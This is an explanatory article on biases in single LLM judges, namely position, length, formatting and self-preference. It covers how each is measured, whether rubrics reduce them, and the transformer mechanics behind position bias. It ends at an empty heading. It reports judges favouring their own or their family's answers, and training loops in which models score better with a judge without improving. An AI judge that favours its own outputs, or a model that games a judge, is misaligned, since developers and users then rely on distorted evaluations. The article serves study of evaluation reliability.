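# Position, length and self-preference biases in single LLM judges, and what rubrics can do about them

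## What is a single LLM judge, and which biases does it show?

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares the output of language models. Its prompt contains a user's question, one or two answers, and instructions about what makes an answer good. It returns a winner, a score or a set of scores. The model that wrote an answer is called its generator. A single judge works without a second judge to check it.

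Developers turned to LLM judges because many chatbot requests have no answer key. A program can run code against tests, but it cannot determine which of two travel posts about Hawaii is more engaging. Older metrics that compare an output's wording with a reference text also do badly on such tasks. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted to grade tasks of this kind in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the first systematic study of LLM judges. People can grade them, but human grading is slow and expensive, as the same group notes in a blog post, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (LMSYS, 2023). A judge model can grade thousands of answers without a human rater and write out a reason for each verdict.

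Benchmarks are the most familiar use. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a judge checks answers in 5,000 health conversations against 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. A judge can also pick the best of several candidate answers to show the user ("best-of-N"), which is useful because checking an answer takes less work than writing a new one. It can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where training shifts a model towards the answers that score well. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers to each prompt and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, score them all. A biased judge does more damage in training than on a leaderboard. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warn of a feedback loop in which models score better with the judge without getting better at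 the task.

### Four judging formats

Suppose a user asks why the Moon always shows the same face to the Earth. One generator replies in two plain sentences, saying that the Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to orbit the Earth, and that the Earth's tidal pull slowed the Moon's spin until the two times matched. Another generator replies with a heading and four bullet points. Three of the bullets say in different words that the Moon turns once per orbit, the fourth adds that an orbit takes about 27 days, and the reply doesn't mention tides. The plain answer is better because only it explains why the two times match, though a reader could reasonably want the 27-day figure too.

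In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge reads both answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The default prompt of Zheng and colleagues instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain itself briefly, and then give its verdict as a letter. The format is well suited to detecting small differences between answers, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 15 pairs for 6 models to 4,950 for 100.

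In *direct scoring*, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number, often from 1 to 10. The plain answer might get an 8 and the bulleted one a 7, or both might get an 8; the prompt doesn't define an 8. The format scales well, but it can miss fine differences, and the scores may drift when someone replaces the judge model.

A *graded rubric* adds a written description of each level. For the Moon question, level 1 could be "gives no correct explanation", level 2 "says that the Moon turns once per orbit" and level 3 "says this and explains how the match arose". The plain answer earns a 3 and the bulleted one a 2. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a looser variant that gives the aspects to score and the range, leaving the judge to decide what each number means.

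A *checklist rubric* breaks the standard into criteria, each of which the judge marks as met or not met. Gunjal and colleagues turn the marks into a score with a weighted average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. Their weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall, meaning a common error that the answer should avoid. With those weights, a checklist for the Moon question could look like this:

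| Criterion | Weight | Plain answer | Bulleted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the Moon turns once on its axis per orbit | 1.0 | met | met |
| Names the Earth's tidal pull as the cause | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Gives the length of an orbit | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Avoids the claim that the Moon does not turn | 0.9 | met | met |

Each answer meets three of the four criteria, so a simple count gives a tie. The weights, chosen before the judge read either answer, break the tie in favor of the plain answer, which scores 2.6/2.9 = 0.90 against 2.2/2.9 = 0.76 for the bulleted one.

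*The Rules of the Game*, a survey of rubric research by Liu, Jin and colleagues, distinguishes the rubric, which is the standard, from the judge, which is the evaluator. A judge can work without a rubric, and it can apply even a careful rubric badly.

### The biases, on the same two answers

*Position bias* is a preference for an answer or option because of where it appears in the prompt. For example, a judge shows this bias if it prefers a plain answer to a bulleted one when the plain answer comes first, but prefers the bulleted one when the two are swapped and nothing else changes. A judge's flip rate is the share of pairs for which its choice of winner changes after a swap.

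*Length bias*, which many papers call verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content warrants. A judge with this bias would score the bulleted answer too high, because three of its bullets make the same point. The fourth bullet adds a fact, so some credit for the extra length is fair.

*Formatting bias* is a preference for headings, lists and other layout when the content is the same. A judge would show this bias if removing the heading and bullets from the second answer, with the rest of the text unchanged, lowered its score.

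*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than they deserve, beyond its general leniency. Suppose the judge wrote the bulleted answer and marks the tidal criterion as met, although the answer never mentions tides. This shows self-preference if the judge overlooks that gap mostly in its own answers, but only leniency if it does so in everyone's. *Family preference* is the same tendency towards the outputs of other models from the judge's developer or model series.

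All of these definitions assume that someone can say what an answer deserves without asking the judge, and that takes some care.

### The 2023 study

Zheng and colleagues gave three of the four biases their standard description in June 2023, when they studied whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could stand in for human raters. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from writing to mathematics. They had six models answer the questions and collected about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better reply.

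On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human votes 85% of the time, and humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. These figures are the basis for the common claim of "over 80%" agreement, but they cover only votes that named a winner. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time and humans agreed with one another 63% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The researchers showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and counted a reversed verdict as a tie, so the 85% excludes the pairs where the order decided GPT-4's choice. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models, from about 70% when they were close to nearly 100% when one was far ahead.

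To measure position bias, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answer each first-turn question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored the first answer. The labels caused part of Claude-v1's inconsistency. When the researchers renamed "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", its consistency rose to 56.2%. Even people could not always tell the answers apart, so the test probably overstates how often order matters between answers of clearly different quality.

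To test for verbosity bias, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded items before the originals. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23, and GPT-4 failed on 2. One padded answer on molecular biology defined transcription and translation twice, and GPT-3.5 praised it as more comprehensive. Repetition is a crude form of padding, so GPT-4's good result is weak evidence of how it would judge answers padded with true but useless material.

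The default prompt in this study already told the judges to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names.

The evidence for what the paper calls self-enhancement bias was much weaker. Compared with human votes, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from their data whether the bias existed. The differences were small, and they saw no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. The 2023 list of biases did not include formatting bias.

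### Rubric engineering and the hope behind it

Rubric engineering means designing the criteria, scale, order, weights and accompanying instructions that a judge receives. The idea comes from education, where a scoring guide helps different markers grade the same essay the same way. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require a rubric for language models to put its criteria into words, organise them, split them into independent units and make each one checkable on its own.

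*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a poorly drafted rubric can leave out important aspects, fold several into one criterion, reward what it should penalize or count the same thing twice. For example, a Moon checklist with one criterion for "turns once per orbit" and another for "spin and orbit take equal time" would give the bulleted answer double credit for one idea.

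The argument for using rubrics to reduce bias is that the usual prompt is vague. A judge asked to pick "the better answer" must also decide what better means, and length, polish or familiarity can sway that decision. Liu and colleagues warn that such open prompts may lead to unstable or biased verdicts. A rubric can ask a narrower question, such as whether a text names tidal pull as the cause. This leaves less room for taste, and a text that repeats the point in three bullets still earns only one mark. Chen and colleagues argue that explicit criteria make evaluation "harder to distort", but they acknowledge that a judge with clear criteria can still respond to cues unrelated to quality.

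An experiment by Gunjal and colleagues supports this. For questions from HealthBench, they paired an answer approved by practitioners with a deliberately altered version, and had judges of several sizes score both from 1 to 10. With a rubric for the specific question, judges of every size gave the approved answer the higher score more often than they did without one, and the smallest judges improved the most. The experiment measured accuracy, and a judge can rank more pairs correctly and still favour long answers or its own.

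The same team then trained a small model with rubric-guided scores as the reward. Compared with training on plain 1-to-10 scores, the best version did up to 31% better in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench grades by rubric, which may inflate the first figure but not the second. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as concision and correctness, did worse than criteria written for each question. The best version gave the judge the whole rubric and let it choose one overall score, which beat the weighted sum of separate marks. This complicates the argument about taste, because the judge kept some of the discretion that a checklist is meant to remove.

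The weaker claim for rubrics is that they *reduce* the biases, meaning that a judge with a rubric shows less bias than the same judge without one on the same test. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on prompt design, makes only this weaker claim when it suggests that criteria which reward appropriate hedging can "partially mitigate" judges' preference for a confident tone. The stronger claim is that rubrics *neutralise* the biases, meaning that any residual bias is too small to change which answer or model ranks higher. A modest reduction is enough to establish the weaker claim, but it may leave enough bias to change the ranking, particularly when two models are nearly level.

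Pombal and colleagues observe that a judge which marks one answer at a time has no pair to put in order, so position cannot bias it. In the first study of self-preference under rubrics, they found that this bias persists even when the criteria are entirely objective, though they had some reason to expect less of it because the judge no longer compares its own answer with a rival's. Rubrics may not remove length bias either. A checklist can take the rival answer out of the prompt, but the judge still reads the whole of a long answer, or of its own, when it decides whether a criterion is met.

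## How can bias be told apart from a correct preference?

A judge that prefers its own answer, or the longer one, may be right, because that answer may be better. If a judge wrote the plain reply to the Moon question and then picks it over the bulleted one, the verdict is correct, but we can't tell from that verdict alone whether having written the reply influenced the judge.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the problem as a formula. Suppose model A judges its own answer against a rival's. Then

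$$P(\text{A's answer wins}) = \sigma(\delta + b)$$

where $\delta$ is the gap in quality between the two answers, $b$ is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. Only the sum affects the verdict. A strong generator with no bias can therefore pick its own answers exactly as often as a weak generator with a large one. To measure $b$, an experimenter has to hold $\delta$ fixed, set it to zero or estimate it from some other source.

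### Swapping the two answers

Position is the easiest case, because swapping two answers changes nothing about their quality. The flip rate does not show whether one slot gains more than the other. The net slot preference does:

$$|P(\text{first wins}) - 0.5|$$

A judge that compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders, with no ties, gives 200 verdicts. If the same answer wins both times on 60 pairs, those pairs yield 60 first-slot wins out of 120, because each winner appears first once and second once. The other 40 pairs flip. If the judge picks the first slot both times on 35 of them and the second slot both times on 5, the flips add 70 first-slot wins. The total is then 130 out of 200, or 0.65, which is a net preference of 0.15 for the first slot. If the flips instead split 20 and 20, they add only 40 first-slot wins, so the total is 100 out of 200 and the net preference is 0. The flip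 rate is 40% in both cases, but always showing one model first on a leaderboard would favor that model in the first case and only add noise in the second.

Real flips can strongly favour one slot. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts them on SummEval, a benchmark of text summaries. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's 908 order-dependent verdicts, 794 favoured the second slot, 1 favoured the first, and the rest had no clear pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such verdicts, with 68 favouring the second slot and 38 the first. Most of the 2023 judges leaned towards the first answer instead. The absolute value in the formula hides this difference in direction, so the sign is worth keeping.

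Ties make the net preference harder to interpret. If a tie counts as a non-win for the first slot, an unbiased judge that ties on 20% of pairs picks the first slot 40% of the time and gets a net preference of |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.1. Without ties, the net preference is at most half the flip rate. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a net preference of 0.192 and a flip rate of 0.189 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, which cannot both come from the same tie-free verdicts. The two figures come from separate protocols, and neither can replace the other.

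A flip is not always a sign of position bias, since a judge that is unsure may give different verdicts on two readings. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) calculate how often such noise can cause flips. If a judge picks one answer with probability $p$ on each reading, whatever the order, its verdict flips when it picks each answer once. This happens with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 0.5. If the judge instead ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability $q$, its verdict flips when it picks the same slot twice. This happens with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is never less than 0.5. The flip rate of 78.8% that they found for Gemma 2 is therefore too high for noise alone, and it fits a judge that picks the first slot about 88% of the time. A flip rate below 50% is not enough to identify the cause.

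### Pairs in which neither answer is better

An experimenter can also build pairs for which the right verdict is a tie, the simplest being two copies of the same text. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) uses "dark current", the current that a light sensor produces in darkness, as its term for any winner that a judge names between exact duplicates. In an exploratory test, three open models declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical text. But when Llama-3.1-8B judged 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist, it named a winner every time, in both orders.

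Their formula splits such false preferences by cause:

$$\text{false preference} = \text{same content wins twice} + \text{same slot wins twice} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{winner in one order, tie in the other})$$

Llama-3.1-8B picked the same slot in both orders on 58 of the 60 pairs and the same content on the other 2. Qwen2.5-14B had almost the same total (0.992 against 1.000), but its choices followed the slot on 32 pairs and the content on 27, with 1 half case. Choices that follow the slot can only be position bias, while those that follow the content could reflect a preference for length or style, or for some merit that the checklist left out.

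A judge can recognise duplicate answers and still favour one position when two answers are close but not identical. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that position bias is now negligible in five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, at 0.04 or less on a scale from −1 to 1. However, it tested them on pairs of identical answers, on which Llama-3.1-8B also looked unbiased.

A judge could also pass all tests of this kind by always declaring a tie, so Usami and colleagues include pairs in which one answer is known to be better. When they gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt, its false preferences fell from 25.8% to 0, but its success on pairs with the smallest gap in quality fell from 94% to 50% because it now called many of them ties. The prompt may have done little more than make the judge less likely to name a winner.

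To test for length bias, Soumik uses two sets of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer is an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the right verdict is a tie. In another 25, one answer is complete and the other is cut off, so the longer one is better. The bias score is the share of expanded pairs on which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share on which it prefers the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. All five judges chose the complete answer in at least 88% of the truncated pairs, so Claude's negative score is unlikely to reflect a general dislike of long answers. The design assumes that the expansions add nothing useful to the reader.

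Soumik again treats a tie as correct when comparing plain prose with the same content formatted with headings and lists, but that assumption is harder to defend for formatting. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. A judge that did the same would get a positive bias score for a mild preference that the annotators shared.

Norman and colleagues measure length bias more simply, as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and find values below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This measure does not remove $\delta$, so a correlation near zero could come from an unbiased judge or from one whose preference for length offsets the lower quality of the long answers in the sample.

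### Errors on a judge's own answers

Self-preference needs a different approach because nobody can change who wrote an answer while keeping the judge and the text the same. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues estimate the quality gap with a panel of three other models. Their DBG score is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the panel's win rate for the same answers. Qwen2.5-72B, judging its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. The panel gave Qwen 54.5%, so the DBG score is −2.2 points and, by the panel's estimate, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. A comparison with Llama as the only other judge would have suggested a slight bias in Qwen, because Llama gave Qwen 50.0%. The panel is an imperfect measure of quality. In a check on 100 pairs, its overall win rate was close to that of human annotators, 66% against 63%, but it agreed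 with them on only 74 of the pairs.

A difference between two win rates can also hide errors that cancel. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split it into unearned credit and unrecognised merit:

$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,u - a\,(1-m)$$

Here $a$ is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better, $u$ is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and $m$ is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is better. A judge might have the better answer on 60 of 100 questions and pick its own answer on 50 of those 60 and on 10 of the other 40. Its bias would be zero because its 60 wins match the 60 it deserves, even though 10 of them are undeserved. For this reason, Roytburg and colleagues study only the undeserved wins.

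Pombal and colleagues do the same for checklist rubrics. They look only at criteria that an answer fails according to the reference verdict, and count how often the judge wrongly marks them as met:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{false-pass rate on the judge's own failures}}{\text{mean false-pass rate on unrelated models' failures}}$$

A judge that is equally lenient towards all models gets a ratio of 1. The denominator excludes models from the judge's own family, because a preference for them would raise the denominator and make self-preference look smaller.

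Suppose a judge wrongly passes 12% of its own failed outputs and 8% of unrelated models' failed outputs, a ratio of 1.5. Another judge wrongly passes 4% and 0.2%, a ratio of 20. Both judges favor their own outputs by almost the same amount, 4 and 3.8 percentage points, and the second makes far fewer mistakes overall. The denominator is tiny for a very accurate judge, so a few errors can produce a large ratio. Reports therefore need to give both rates alongside the ratio.

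The ratio is also harder to interpret when the judge is a strong generator, because the judge's own failures may be subtler than other models' failures and so harder for any judge to catch. Pombal and colleagues check for this by grouping the answers by difficulty, measured by how accurately all 12 of their judges graded them, and recomputing the ratio within each group. If difficulty alone explained the ratio, it would fall to 1 in every group.

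Roytburg and colleagues use a stricter control. For a question the judge got wrong, they measure the probability that it prefers its own wrong answer to another model's correct one. Then they replace the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer and measure again. They count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference, because a judge that cannot solve a problem will often fail to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it.

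On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 54.1% chance of winning, but only 20.0 points of this remained after the control. For Llama-3.2-3B, 30.6% became −5.1 points, so it slightly favored other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. This is strong evidence against the raw figures in earlier studies, though the Qwen2.5-72B figure rests on 20 questions. The control also matches answers only by outcome, and one wrong answer can be much more plausible than another. But the researchers found similar results when they used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

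### One answer, several judges

Many questions have no answer key, but an experimenter can still test for bias by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, using 620 clinical questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search platform. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen series, answered every question and then judged the answers. Each judge saw all eight answers to a question in random order and without the models' names, scored each from 0 to 5 on five criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst without ties. The ranking did not have to follow the scores.

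Their main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares the rank that an answer receives from its own model with the average rank that it receives from the seven outside judges:

$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

where $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$. Low ranks are good, so a positive value means that the model places its own answer higher than the others do. The quality of the answer is the same in both terms and drops out. Averaged over all judges and questions, the bias was 1.22 positions, out of a possible seven.

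Two secondary measures use the same data. Answer Score Bias is the judge's own score for its answer minus the outside judges' average score for it. Own-Answer Win Rate is the share of competing answers that the judge ranks below its own. They can point in opposite directions:

| Judge | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-Answer Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
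| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

GPT-5.6 Terra scores its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges do, yet ranks them above 93.7% of competitors. Its scores make it look harsh on itself, although its rankings show it is one of the most biased judges in the study. The scores are misleading because they also reflect how strict each judge is in general. A strict judge can mark its own answer down and still rank it near the top if it marks the rivals down further. Strictness doesn't affect the rankings because every judge assigns the same eight places.

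The win rate can't separate bias from a correct preference because it also depends on the quality of the answers. Qwen 3.5 122B's answers are weak, so it rarely wins, but it still ranks them higher than other judges do. Claude Opus 5 nearly always wins, and the outside judges also place it first overall.

Answer Rank Bias also has a low ceiling for strong generators, because a judge cannot rank its own answers above first place. A win rate of 99.4% against seven rivals means that Opus ranks its own answers at about 1.04 on average. Its Answer Rank Bias is 0.97, so the outside judges rank the same answers at about 2.0 on average. Opus could therefore have raised its answers by only about one position, and it raised them by nearly that much. Terra's Answer Rank Bias is higher, at 2.22, but this does not establish that Opus is the less biased judge.

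The outside judges also provide the reference verdict here, and they may be wrong. A judge could rank its own answer higher because it alone correctly identifies the right treatment. Ansari and colleagues have not completed their physician review, so they cannot rule this out for any particular answer. This explanation is less convincing for the overall pattern, because all eight judges moved their own answers up, including the two whose answers the panel ranked last.

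### Rows and columns

Awuni and colleagues show the advantage of keeping the answer fixed most clearly, by deriving what goes wrong otherwise. They took four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and had a judge from each family compare every pair of families on 194 prompts in both orders, which makes 194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own text, so the study measures a judge's preference for its own model family.

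In each comparison the judge splits one point between two answers, and a flipped pair counts as half a point each. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average support that judge family $j$ gives to candidate family $c$. The results form a table with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate, and every entry has three parts:

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is the general strength of candidate $c$, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support that judge $j$ gives to candidate $c$. The $b_c$ average to zero over the candidates, and the $\gamma_{jc}$ average to zero along every row and column. The family preference of family $f$ is $\gamma_{ff}$.

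The obvious test stays within a row and asks whether the Qwen judge supports Qwen more than it supports the other three families. Because the $b$ terms and the row's $\gamma$ terms each sum to zero, the average of the other three entries is $0.5 - \tfrac{1}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, and the difference comes to

$$\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

The strength of the candidate is still in it. The alternative is to stay within a column and ask whether Qwen gets more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three judges. Now $b_f$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

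$$\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

The strongest and the weakest family show how much this matters:

| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's mean support for the other families | Row difference | Other judges' mean support for this family | Column difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

The Qwen and Yi judges favour their own families by the same amount when compared by columns. Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair by rows because Qwen's strength inflates its row figure and Yi's weakness hides a real preference. Across the four families, the row figures correlate with ability at r = 0.95 and the column figures at r = −0.24. Four points are too few to read much into either correlation, but the algebra doesn't depend on these data.

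In a balanced design like this one, the error disappears from the overall average because the strengths sum to zero, so both methods give an average family preference of 0.067. An older study that compared within rows may therefore be right that judges favour their own families in general but wrong about which judges do so most.

The column method treats the other judges' average as neutral, so it has the same weakness as Answer Rank Bias. Awuni and colleagues tested this on 248 comparisons where two human annotators agreed, estimating the same-family effect with and without the human verdict as a control. The effect barely changed, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. If the judges had favoured same-family answers only because those answers were better, controlling for the human verdict should have shrunk the effect.

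Position bias can also hide family preference, because a pair counts as a tie whenever the judge's verdict flips with the order of the answers. On pairs where the judges picked the same winner in both orders, the average family preference was 0.211, about three times the average over all pairs. That subset over-represents the steadier judges, so 0.211 is no better as an estimate, but judges that flip often may well favor their own family more than their scores show.

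### Agreement and repeatability

Developers often validate a judge with a single number, its rate of agreement with human verdicts. Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two raters, corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

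RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer, is an extreme example because its standard loading code puts the better answer first in every pair. A judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time, for whatever reason, gets 90% agreement. Chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order before they could use the benchmark to evaluate their judges.

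Zheng and colleagues found 66% agreement between GPT-4 and human voters on MT-Bench with ties included. Chance agreement would be 33%, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026 and found kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. The newest models hardly improve on GPT-4, but disagreement among the human voters limits how high any judge can score. On JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, the same judges' kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88.

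Norman and colleagues also stress that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points. Roughly half of this gap arises because their raw agreement leaves out the pairs that people called ties, though they attribute the gap to chance. With chance agreement at one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78, whereas they equate it with about 0.48. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement, which is close to the figure for GPT-4 with ties included.

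Kappa doesn't measure bias because it doesn't show the direction of a judge's errors. Two judges can have the same kappa even if one spreads its errors evenly and the other always errs in favour of its own answers.

Repeatability is even weaker evidence of fairness, because a judge that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly. Norman and colleagues had judges grade the same pairs three to five times and measured how closely the runs matched, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992, the highest in the study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988, but these two judges also had the largest net slot preferences, 0.192 and 0.125. The treatment of ties may distort the 0.192 figure, but Qwen 3 8B also changed its verdict on 37% of the JudgeBench pairs when the answers were swapped, and it did so almost identically on every run.

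## Why does the order of the answers change the verdict?

Swapping two answers changes the calculation a judge runs on them, even though their wording stays the same. This happens because of how the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, passes information from one part of a text to another.

### How an answer's place enters the calculation

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then revises these lists in a series of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's list. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token. If the prompt asks a judge for "A" or "B" and nothing else, that prediction is the verdict.

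Attention has to settle how much each token takes from every other token. For this, the layer computes three further lists for each token: a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more it takes of that other token's value. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, write the step as

$$H = \left[\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_{PE}\,K_{PE}^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) \odot \mathbb{1}_{\text{causal}}\right] V$$

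Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d$ is the length of a query. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for each pair of tokens. Softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and $H$ holds the resulting weighted averages of the values. Position enters only through the causal mask $\mathbb{1}_{\text{causal}}$ and the position encoding $PE$. The other steps in a transformer process each token separately, so they would give the same results in any order.

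The causal mask sets each token's attention weights on later tokens to zero. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and the mask prevents them from copying it during training. If a judge's prompt contains the question about the Moon, then the plain answer, then the bulleted one, the tokens of the plain answer take in information from the question but not from the bulleted answer, while the tokens of the bulleted answer take in information from both the question and the plain answer. Swapping the answers reverses which one the judge represents using information from the other. An instruction to ignore the order may shift the attention weights, but it does not change the mask.

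Position encoding gives the model each token's position. The most common method, rotary position embedding, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. This method tends to give distant tokens less weight. The judge writes its verdict after both answers, so the first answer is farther from the verdict by the length of the second.

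### Pulls towards the start and the end

Most of the judges in the 2023 study leaned towards the first answer, although distance alone would favour the second. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain how a bias towards the start can arise. Later tokens absorb information from earlier ones, so an early token affects the end of the text both directly and through the tokens in between.

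A toy prompt of four tokens shows the effect. The tokens represent, in order, the instructions, the first answer, the second answer and the verdict position, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the verdict position gets 25% of its information from each of the four. In the second layer it averages over the same four tokens, but the second answer's token now carries some of the first answer, while the mask stops the first answer's token from carrying any of the second. The first answer's share is now 27% and the second answer's is 15%.

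Wu and colleagues prove that as more layers of this kind are added, the first token's share approaches 100%. In a judge's prompt, that token is part of the instructions, so the shares of both answers would approach zero.

Deep models in real use do not collapse in this way, and Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the discrepancy to residual connections. A transformer layer adds the output of attention to a token's existing list and does not replace it. They describe the flow of information through layer $t$ as

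$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

where $A^{(t)}$ contains the attention weights, $I$ leaves every token as it was, and $\lambda_t$ is the relative strength of attention. A small $\lambda_t$ keeps more information where it already is, which favours tokens near the end. A position encoding that prefers nearby tokens pulls the same way. Adding these two pulls to the toy prompt first shrinks the first answer's lead and then reverses it:

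| Toy prompt after two layers | Share of first answer | Share of second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask only | 27% | 15% |
| With residual connections ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 19% | 16% |
| With residual connections, and attention that halves with each step of distance | 13% | 21% |

In real models, the three pulls usually combine into a U shape, with more influence at the start and end of a text than in the middle. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the influence they predicted for each token with its measured influence on next-word prediction, in 30 combinations of model and text collection. Their average error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 (identical profiles) to 1 (the largest possible distance), compared with 0.62 for a version without residual connections.

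This theory explains why order can matter, but it doesn't predict which answer a given judge will favour. It measures influence rather than approval, so if the first answer contains an error, more influence could count against it. The measurements also come from next-word prediction on ordinary text, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to task performance for future work.

Models in the same series can favour opposite positions. Wang and colleagues tested the Qwen 1.5 series on RewardBench, placing the better answer first in one run and second in another. The 4-billion-parameter model strongly favoured the second position, picking the better answer 29.5% of the time when it came first and 76.6% when it came second. The 110-billion-parameter model favoured the first position, with 87.2% when the better answer came first and 75.7% when it came second. The smallest models in the study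 generally favoured the second answer and the largest the first. Architecture makes the two positions unequal, but training seems to determine how strong the bias is and which position it favours.

### How large the bias is in recent judges

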